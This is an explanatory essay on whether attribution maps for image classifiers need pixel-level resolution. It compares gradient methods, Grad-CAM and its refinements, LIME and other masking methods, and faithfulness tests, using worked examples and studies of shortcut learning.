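# Whether reliable explanations of image classifiers need pixel-level detail

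## How pixel-level and coarse explanation maps are made

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. An attribution map is meant to explain one such label by scoring how much each part of the picture contributed to the classifier's output for that class. Researchers disagree about how detailed the map has to be. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goldfinch", and one method covers the bird's head with a blob while another marks the outline of the beak. Some researchers would rely only on the outline, because the blob doesn't show which edges or textures the network used. Others find the blob sufficient, or even more trustworthy, and still others doubt that marking places in a picture explains the label at all.

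The blob and the outline come from different calculations, and much of the disagreement is about what those calculations measure.

### From a photograph to a map

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its 50,176 pixels. The network then computes a score for every class it has learned. The label is the class with the highest score (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*). A last step usually converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

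Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, formally define the attribution problem as finding how much each input number xᵢ contributes to S, the network's output for one class. These contributions, arranged in the shape of the picture, form the map. Software usually colours positive contributions red and negative ones blue. Each map is for one picture and one class, so a photograph of a goldfinch with a cat beneath it has one map for "goldfinch" and another for "cat".

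A map's resolution is the number and size of the units that receive separate scores. A pixel-level, or fine-grained, map has a score for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. A coarse map has scores only for regions or the cells of a small grid, and software then enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Both maps end up the same size, so a viewer cannot tell their resolution from the size of the picture. Resolution matters because it determines whether the units are small enough to isolate a visual cue, which is a property of the image (such as an edge, texture, colour or object part) that changes the classifier's output.

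### Gradient times input

The gradient of a class score tells us, for every input number, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number changed very slightly. Networks learn by means of gradients, so the machinery for computing them is already there, and one backward pass through the network yields all 150,528 of them. Gradient times input multiplies each by the input number itself:

Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

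The reason for the multiplication is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which does nothing except multiply each pixel by a fixed weight and add up the products. There the gradient for a pixel is its weight, and weight times brightness is exactly what the pixel put into the sum. Take a grey picture of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight for "goldfinch" | Gradient times input |
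|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Sum | | | 3.6 |

The four scores add up to the classifier's output of 3.6. Pixel 2 counts against the label. Pixel 4 has the largest weight but contributes nothing because it is black. The method generally gives little credit to inputs close to zero because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains, the multiplication compares the input with an all-zero reference. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If zero stands for black, the map will never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognises it correctly.

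For colour pictures, it is common to add the three products at each pixel to get one score per pixel. Real networks are not linear, but many consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, shows that a ReLU network without bias terms (constants that its units add regardless of the input) acts as a weighted sum for any given photograph, with weights specific to that photograph, so the scores again sum exactly to the output. If the network has bias terms, part of the output comes from them and is not assigned to any pixel.

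Gradient-based scores can also mislead where the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) construct a network with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of zero, although the input raised the output by 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline (for photographs, usually a black image) to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The scores therefore sum to the change in output, which in the example is 2 × ½ = 1. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, is meant for gradients that fluctuate sharply between pictures no person could tell apart. It adds random noise to copies of the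 photograph, makes a map of each copy and averages the maps. Using more than about 50 copies brings little visible improvement.

### Grad-CAM

The blob over the goldfinch's head is typical of Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a method for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording where and how strongly some pattern occurs. The network shrinks these grids from one stage to the next, until the last ones have few cells. Along the way, the patterns they record change from simple things such as edges to something closer to object parts.

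Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, do not follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels. They stop at the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaningful content and spatial detail. The first step is to compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and to average it over the cells of each map. This gives one weight per feature map, or channel:

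αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The second step adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j) )

Many networks reduce a 224×224 photograph to a 7×7 grid by the last convolutional layer, so Z is 49. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps or more, but a simplified example can use two, one that responds to beaks and one that responds to leaves. If the gradients for the beak map sum to 24.5 over the grid, its weight for "goldfinch" is 24.5 / 49 = 0.5. If those for the leaf map sum to −9.8, its weight is −0.2. In a cell where the beak map is 4 and the leaf map is 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a cell where the beak map is 0 and the leaf map is 3, the total is −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju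 and colleagues discard negative totals because they want only the evidence for the class, and negative cells probably belong to other things in the picture.

Averaging a feature map's gradient over the grid gives the map the same weight in every cell, even if the gradient was positive in one corner and negative in another. Gradient times input does not average the gradient.

The result is a grid of 49 numbers. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells, enlarges the grid to 224×224 and produces the soft edges of the blob, but adds no information. Each cell stands for 32×32 = 1,024 pixels, so a beak 20 pixels long could fit in a single cell along with the eye. Some other networks have somewhat finer grids. For VGG and AlexNet, two older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14×14, so each cell covers 256 pixels of a photograph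 of the same size.

Guided Grad-CAM is a hybrid of coarse and pixel-level maps. It multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a fine-grained map from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values when passing back through ReLUs. The product has fine lines only in the regions that the Grad-CAM map highlights.

### Masking superpixels

A third family of methods doesn't use gradients. These methods cover part of the image, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. Covering each pixel separately would take 50,176 runs, so they usually cover superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels treated as one unit. A standard segmentation algorithm finds the superpixels before the classifier runs, so their borders follow the colours in the image and don't depend on the network.

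*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of this type. LIME makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each copy, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's score is its coefficient in that formula.

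A photograph with two superpixels, the bird and the background, is enough to show the principle. Say the probability of "goldfinch" is 0.9 for the whole photograph, 0.7 with the background greyed out, 0.3 with the bird greyed out, and 0.1 with both grey. The formula

probability = 0.1 + 0.6 × bird + 0.2 × background,

where each word stands for 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is grey, reproduces all four numbers. The bird gets a score of 0.6 and the background 0.2, and every pixel inside a region takes on the score of that region.

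*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that the LIME software defaults to 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. In a 224×224 photograph, 50 superpixels average about 1,000 pixels each, roughly the area of a Grad-CAM cell. They can be switched on and off in more than a quadrillion combinations, so the 1,000 copies are a tiny sample. Even so, a linear formula is unlikely to match all the copies, so LIME gives more weight to those that resemble the original photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues want the formula to be locally faithful, meaning it should match the classifier's behaviour near this one picture but need not hold elsewhere.

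*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP as part of a wider framework called SHAP. KernelSHAP keeps the procedure but changes the weights. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), these weights make the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory. A superpixel's Shapley value is the change in output when it becomes visible, averaged over every order in which the superpixels could appear one at a time.

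Some masking methods fall between fine and coarse. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use random masks instead of superpixels. To make each mask, they draw a small grid of random on-and-off cells, enlarge it with soft edges and shift it by a random distance. They lay thousands of these masks over the photograph, one at a time, and score each pixel by the classifier's average output over the masks that left it visible. Every pixel has its own score, but neighbouring pixels get nearly the same one because the masks are smooth.

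### Judging a map

A map's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier used. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, the shorter of two papers under that name, define it as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map has to mark the road, but a test that compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the car will count this as an error.

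Nobody has an independent record of what the network used, so researchers measure a map's faithfulness indirectly. To compute the deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues, they remove pixels from the full photograph, starting with those the map ranks most important, and track the probability of the class. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low area is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on, so the top-ranked pixels mattered. For the insertion score, they add pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a high area is good.

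A small example uses the goldfinch photograph divided into four quarters, one of which contains the head. It compares a map that ranks the head's quarter first with a map that ranks the quarters in reverse order. The probabilities are invented, and both scores use a plain grey fill.

| Score and map | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, head first | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
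| Deletion, head last | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, head first | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, head last | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

The percentages give the share of pixels removed or added. The area is the sum of the four strips under the straight lines joining the points. For deletion with the head first, this is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.30, with the strips' average heights in brackets. The map that ranks the head first does better on both scores. The calculation uses only each map's ranking, so two maps with very different numbers but the same order would tie.

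The result also depends on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a blank canvas for a balloon, whatever the patch contains. For insertion, they therefore start from a heavily blurred version of the photograph, which has no sharp borders. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

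A randomisation check tests whether a map changes when random weights replace the ones the network has learned. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* traces this check to 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues.

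## The argument that reliable interpretation needs pixel-level detail

The demand for fine detail goes back to Selvaraju and colleagues, who invented Grad-CAM, the best-known coarse map. In the shorter of their two 2016 papers on the method, they wrote that a good visual explanation should be class-discriminative, marking the object that belongs to the class and leaving out the others, and high-resolution, capturing fine detail.

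The Grad-CAM paper uses a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat as its example. Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method, produces crisp lines on both animals, and a viewer can't tell its map for "tiger cat" from its map for "boxer". Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" highlights only the cat, but as a blob. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps, which keeps the fine lines on the cat, including its stripes. The stripes, which the blob doesn't show, let a viewer guess why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat.

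Selvaraju and colleagues then tested the hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM, on paid online workers. The workers saw a map of a photograph with two labelled objects and had to name the object the map was meant to explain. They were right in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation, where guessing would give 50%. They also used the maps to judge which of two networks was more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. They favoured the network known to be better by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. In a third test, the researchers covered patches of the photograph and recorded how the class score changed. The Guided Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.26 with those changes, compared with 0.17 for Guided Backpropagation.

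All of these comparisons are between pixel-level maps. They are evidence that a coarse map improves a fine one by removing the wrong animal, but they don't show whether the fine lines add anything to the coarse map, which an argument for pixel-level detail has to establish.

### The claim and its premises

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021) argue in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* that reliable interpretability "requires fine-grained results providing detailed information about the visual cues" that the network exploits. They accept that coarse maps may be good enough for weakly supervised object localisation, in which a program learns to find objects from image labels instead of hand-drawn boxes.

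The argument is roughly that networks recognise things partly by edges and textures, which a map enlarged from a small grid cannot show, and that nobody can rely on a network without knowing which cues it uses. A map that is supposed to justify reliance would therefore have to be detailed.

Ruiz and colleagues cite earlier work which found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture. Knowing which cues a network uses matters in the applications they have in mind, such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, because the network may rely on an artefact in its training data. A blob over the goldfinch's head could come from a network that responds to the shape of the beak or from one that responds to the colour of the feathers. These two networks would disagree about a bird with the same colours and a different beak.

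Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) calculate in *CAMERAS* that interpolation generates 99.9% of the values when a 7×7 grid is enlarged to 224×224, which supports the premise about enlarged maps. They also object that Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which discards the differences between cells before any enlargement.

A small example makes the loss of information concrete. Take a region of four pixels, all with brightness 1, and two linear classifiers that score it by gradient times input:

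| Classifier | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Regional average | Output now | Output with pixels 2 and 4 black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | +3 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Classifier A responds to stripes in a region of an image, and classifier B responds to the region's overall brightness. Painting stripes on the region triples A's output and halves B's. A map with a single score for the region gives it 0.5 for both classifiers, and enlarging the map cannot recover the difference. I think this is the strongest part of the argument for pixel-level detail, because it does not depend on any particular method or network.

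However, the example assumes the pixel scores are correct. Jalwana and colleagues note that gradients are extremely sensitive to small changes in the signal, which is why Grad-CAM averages them. A pattern of +3 and −2 could be a stripe detector or noise. Grad-CAM also doesn't average pixel scores. One of its feature maps may already record where the stripes are, but that information is lost when Grad-CAM adds the maps together. Pixel-level detail is therefore one way to recover the cue, but it may not be the only one.

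### Disentangled Masked Backpropagation

Ruiz and colleagues needed a pixel-level map that people could read, but gradient times input usually looks like noise. They think this happens because the network's last features mix information that affects the class score with information that doesn't, and the map shows both. They developed Disentangled Masked Backpropagation (DMBP) to try to separate the two.

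The method starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear around each input, so that, leaving out bias terms, the class score is a weighted sum of the input numbers:

y = wᵀ Ŵ_L … Ŵ₂ Ŵ₁ x

Here x is the photograph, w holds the weights of the final score, and Ŵₗ is the weight matrix of layer l with zeros in the rows for units that the ReLUs set to zero. The gradient is the product of everything in front of x.

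DMBP then gives each unit a mask value σ between 0 and 1. In a convolutional network, this means one value for every cell of every feature map. One backward pass multiplies the gradient at each unit by σ and yields the positive part of the score, y⁺. Another multiplies it by 1 − σ and yields the negative part, y⁻. The remainder is the nuisance part, y~ = y − y⁺ − y⁻. The method adjusts the masks to minimise

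y⁻ − y⁺ + |y~|

This maximizes the positive part, minimizes the negative part, and brings the total of the nuisance part close to zero.

Suppose the score for "goldfinch" is 2 because a route through the network starting at the beak adds 4 and a route starting at some leaves subtracts 2. Each route passes through two units of its own, and those two units share a mask value. The positive part is then 4 times the square of the beak mask, minus 2 times the square of the leaf mask.

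| Beak mask | Leaf mask | y⁺ | y⁻ | y~ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.22 | −1.58 | 0.36 | −4.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 | −6.00 |

As the loss falls, the evidence for and against the label separates. Real networks are less tidy, because many routes share units.

The final map is the sum of the positive and negative gradients, each multiplied by the photograph, and omits the nuisance part. In networks with bias terms, each backward pass must also collect the biases' share of the score. In one published example, the pixels of a dog count towards "dog", those of a cat beside it count against, and the background counts for almost nothing.

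This whole process must be repeated for each photograph. Ruiz and colleagues run 200 optimisation steps, which takes about 20 seconds for a 224×224 image on an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass. They accept the longer running time because they aim for accuracy rather than speed.

### Results against Grad-CAM

The main test starts from a blurred photograph and uses the insertion score, where higher is better. It covers two networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and two datasets, ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. Photographs in PASCAL VOC often have labels for several objects.

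| Dataset and network | DMBP | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

DMBP clearly outperforms Grad-CAM on VOC. On ImageNet, the two are effectively tied for ResNet-50, since a gap of 0.01 means little without a measure of spread, and Grad-CAM's coarse map scores higher for VGG16. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge the VGG16 result but object that Grad-CAM's maps are still coarser and less informative. They may be right, but that is a judgement about how the maps look, and the insertion score was meant to provide firmer evidence.

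Insertion reveals little about negative evidence, so a complementary score inserts the lowest-scoring pixels first and tracks the probability of the other objects labelled in the photograph. If the map for "dog" correctly marks the cat's pixels as evidence against that label, inserting them should make "cat" more probable. DMBP scores 0.16 against Grad-CAM's 0.13 with VGG16, and 0.22 against 0.21 with ResNet-50. These margins are small, given that standard Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero.

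The randomisation check gave a more decisive result. Ruiz and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, made new maps and computed their rank correlation with the originals. For Guided Backpropagation the correlation was 0.99, so its fine lines barely depended on what the last layer had learned. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.45 for Guided Grad-CAM, and between −0.03 and 0.02 for DMBP. DMBP's edges therefore depend on the network. But a map of pure noise would also have a correlation near zero, so passing the check doesn't establish that the edges are the right ones.

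### Whether the detail made the difference

The three parts of the DMBP score always add up to the output, but only because the nuisance part is defined as whatever is left over. In the goldfinch table, every row sums to 2. Many other splits would also add up to the output, and the loss selects the one with the strongest evidence on both sides. This preference is reasonable, but the researchers chose it rather than discovering it in the network.

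The nuisance term also has a flaw. It penalises the total of the nuisance part, so contributions of +5 and −5 from two different pixels can both vanish from the map without penalty. The starting masks matter as well. Random ones gave worse results in some cases, and Ruiz and colleagues instead set them according to the signs of the gradients. A different start could produce a different map for the same network and photograph.

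The scores also do not isolate the effect of resolution. The best evidence comes from the same paper, where Ruiz and colleagues compare DMBP with plain gradient times input. Both methods assign one value to each pixel. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the plain map scores 0.26 and DMBP 0.57, so the whole improvement came from sorting the contributions rather than from extra detail. On VOC with VGG16, a variant that maximised only the positive part scored 0.62, better than the full method's 0.57.

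Besides DMBP, the comparison includes seven gradient-based pixel-level methods, and all seven scored below Grad-CAM in three of the four settings. The table also shows that Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine lines to the Grad-CAM map, never beat plain Grad-CAM. Those lines come from Guided Backpropagation, which failed the randomisation check. The result therefore shows that detail from an unreliable source can make a map worse, but it doesn't prove that detail is useless.

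A cleaner experiment would average the DMBP map over blocks of 32×32 pixels and score it again. If the score stayed the same, the detail would have contributed nothing that insertion can measure. A defender could still reply that insertion tests only the order of the pixels, and that a person can learn more about the cue from one map than from another with the same score, for example by seeing the stripes on the tiger cat. But that defender could no longer use the scores as evidence for the claim.

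### Sharpening coarse maps

Some researchers have tried to get the detail without abandoning Grad-CAM's basic recipe. In 2021, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, dropped the averaging. Each cell of a feature map gets its own weight, which is its gradient if positive and zero otherwise:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j) )

This makes earlier layers, which have finer grids, usable, and LayerCAM combines maps from several layers. It was designed to locate objects with pixel accuracy, a task for which Ruiz and colleagues thought coarse maps might be enough. Jiang and colleagues tested it on localisation and segmentation, where a map scores well for covering the object even if the network did not use all of it. Researchers who study small objects have also adopted LayerCAM. For example, *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring, applies it to a detector because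 animals in aerial images are often small, faint or partly hidden.

Gradients become noisy in early layers, and *Region-CAM* (2025) warns that the resulting maps may be inaccurate. FG-CAM, the method Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) present in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, therefore starts from the last layer and works backwards. It takes the weighted feature maps of Grad-CAM or a similar method before they are added together, and passes the importance of each cell to the cells in the layer before it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a cell has importance 6 and its inputs contributed 2, 4 and −3, they receive 2, 4 and 0. Repeating this layer by layer can extend the map to the pixels.

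Qiu and colleagues score one method at several resolutions, which is close to the experiment missing from the 2021 paper. The figures below are the insertion score minus the deletion score for VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and higher is better.

| Method | 14×14 | 28×28 | 56×56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.285 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| LayerCAM | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.429 |
| FG-CAM, starting from Grad-CAM | 0.506 | 0.498 | 0.494 |

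None of these columns is the last layer, where Grad-CAM is normally applied, so its row does not show how faithful its usual coarse heatmap is. FG-CAM's score hardly changes across its row, although the number of cells rises sixteenfold. In a separate test at full pixel resolution, which also counted negative scores, it was 0.521. The added detail therefore did not measurably reduce FG-CAM's faithfulness, but it improved it little, if at all. A map that looks cleaner is not necessarily more faithful. At 14×14, denoising raised the share of the map's total inside the box around the object from 51% to 67%, but lowered the combined score from 0.506 to 0.491.

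Jalwana and colleagues enlarge the photograph instead. Their method, CAMERAS, feeds the network copies of increasing size, up to about 1,000 pixels across. At that size, the last-layer grid has roughly 31×31 cells instead of 7×7. CAMERAS averages the activations and gradients over the copies and multiplies them cell by cell. The extra detail does come from the network, but from its response to pictures larger than the one it originally classified.

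The origin of the detail is less clear with learned upsamplers. *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges a network's features from 14×14 to 224×224 before computing the map. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) does something similar, computing each fine-grained feature as a weighted average of the coarse ones, with weights that depend partly on the photograph's colours and textures. The beak may therefore have a sharp border in the map because it has one in the photograph, so the border doesn't show whether the network used the beak as a cue. Jalwana and colleagues had already warned that sharpening a map with outside information can make it fail randomisation checks.

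*Finer-CAM* (2025) keeps the map's resolution the same but explains the difference between the scores for the target class and a similar class, so that features common to both drop out. For two species of finch, the shared beak would fade from the map and a distinctive wing marking would remain. If a fairly coarse map can single out the marking, then comparing classes can provide some of what people want from fine detail.

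The most recent successor is RefineCAM, introduced in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026). RefineCAM enlarges the maps from an early layer and all the chosen deeper layers, then multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.65, whereas a noisy background pixel with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.03. If one map misses a region, the other maps cannot restore it.

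On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the results depended on the network and the starting method. Refining raised the score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer network. It lowered the score of Guided Grad-CAM on all four networks. The unrefined maps in this comparison came from the earliest layer, so the gains are over noisy fine maps rather than the usual coarse ones. Marking a smaller area also raises the score, and multiplying values below 1 tends to shrink the area. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) caution that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful and that high resolution can amplify noise.

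Domeniconi and colleagues also defend a narrower claim than the one from 2021, that how much detail an explanation needs depends on the task. Their example is a dermatologist who checks whether the border of a mole is irregular, a possible sign of cancer. A blob over the mole would not tell her whether the network had responded to the border or to the colour inside it. On this argument, a coarse map fails when the cues that need telling apart are closer together than the width of the map's cells, but it may be adequate when they are farther apart.

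## The argument that coarse maps are enough for many purposes

Many doubts about classifiers concern cues that are much farther apart than the border of a mole and the colour inside it, such as whether a network recognised an animal or the snow behind it, or a lesion or the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A coarse map can show which cue the network used in both cases. Defenders of coarse maps can also argue that people want only a few of the causes behind a decision, and that the deep layers used by methods like Grad-CAM hold the most class-specific information.

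### Questions of place

The hospital's label is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the class in the training data but is not what the class means. The 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 contain another well-known shortcut. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used these photographs to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches by their edges, pools the descriptions over larger areas and applies a linear formula. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

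The researchers explained both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a pixel-level method that passes the output backwards through the layers and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The network's maps marked horses and riders. The Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers edited out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network was hardly affected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car "horse".

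Although LRP is a pixel-level method, the finding concerns regions of the image. The evidence was in the corner and not on the horse. The map that showed this was itself rather coarse, because the classifier describes nothing smaller than a patch and LRP therefore had to spread each patch's score evenly over its pixels.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then shrank the maps, discarding more detail, and sorted them into clusters. The horse maps fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles, the tag in upright photographs and the tag in wide ones. The aeroplane clusters led them to discover that the neural network relied partly on the filler pixels that make a photograph square, a shortcut they had missed when they inspected maps by eye. They shrank the maps to make the analysis faster and statistically easier, so the result suggests that this analysis didn't need fine detail, but not that the detail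 did harm.

In the full Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used coarse maps from the start to examine a VGG-16 network trained to tell doctors from nurses. They trained it on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in a further test. The maps marked faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses without changing the size of each class. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and its maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

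Those who want detail can rightly reply that a blob on the face doesn't show whether the network relied on hair length, make-up or the shape of the jaw, and that it took the pattern of errors and a count of the pictures to identify sex as the problem. But the researchers didn't need to know which facial feature the network used, because any of them would have been the wrong evidence for "nurse" and the remedy would have been the same.

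### When the cues lie in different cells

These cases suggest that a faithful coarse map can show which of two cues a classifier used if the cues have no cells of the map in common. If they occupy the same cells, the map can't show this, because it would be the same whichever cue the classifier used.

On a 7×7 grid with cells 32 pixels wide, a watermark 60 pixels wide in the bottom left corner occupies two cells, and a horse in the middle of the picture occupies different ones. A cat's ear 25 pixels wide may fit in a single cell, along with the fur on it.

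| Hypotheses | Where the cues lie | What a coarse map can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark or horse | Corner cells; central cells | Which of the two the classifier used |
| Ear shape or the fur on the ear | The same cell | Nothing |
| Ear shape or fur anywhere on the cat | The ear's cell; that cell and the body's cells | High scores on the body favour fur; a high score on the ear alone leaves the question open |

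The rule has limits. Enlarging the grid blurs the borders between cells, so cues in neighbouring cells may be hard to separate by eye. A cue may also be too thin to show up on the map. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help outline objects, it missed some very thin bicycles, which they thought might be due to the 14×14 grid. The rule also covers only hypotheses that somebody has thought of. A high score in an unexpected place, such as the filler around an aeroplane, can prompt a new hypothesis, but a high score on the object itself would look normal even if the classifier was using an unexpected cue there.

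### Ranking regions over a whole dataset

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic use of regional scores in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a classifier relies on cues to a sensitive attribute such as sex, even if people can't see those cues. It compares three networks: the one being tested, a baseline trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex.

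OSCAR divides each attribution map into regions, averages the scores in each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. A network's profile lists each region's median rank over all the test images. OSCAR then uses straight-line fits to predict the profiles of the test network and the sex classifier from the baseline profile, subtracts the predictions and correlates the remainders. A high partial correlation means that the test network departs from the baseline in the same regions as the sex classifier.

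An invented example with four regions of a face shows the calculation for a network that is supposed to recognise blond hair:

| Region | Baseline rank | Test rank | Sex rank | Test remainder | Sex remainder | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Eyes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.28 |
| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1.7 | −1.6 | 2.72 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

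The products add up to 3.6. The squared remainders sum to 4.2 and 4.8, and dividing 3.6 by the square root of 4.2 × 4.8 gives a partial correlation of 0.80. The mouth contributes most of this correlation, so it is the most likely cause.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in CelebA face photographs, fluid around the lungs in CheXpert chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in ADNI brain scans. They introduced the shortcuts deliberately. The biased CelebA training set, for example, had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. They made the maps with Grad-CAM. For the brain scans, the partial correlation was 0.89. As they made the CelebA and CheXpert training sets more balanced, the correlation fell below zero on CelebA and towards zero on CheXpert.

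They also used the regional scores to repair the networks, turning down the regions that matched the sex classifier and turning up those that matched the baseline. The accuracies below are for whichever of the four combinations of label and sex the network classified least accurately.

| Dataset and network | Partial correlation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with shuffled regions |
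|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

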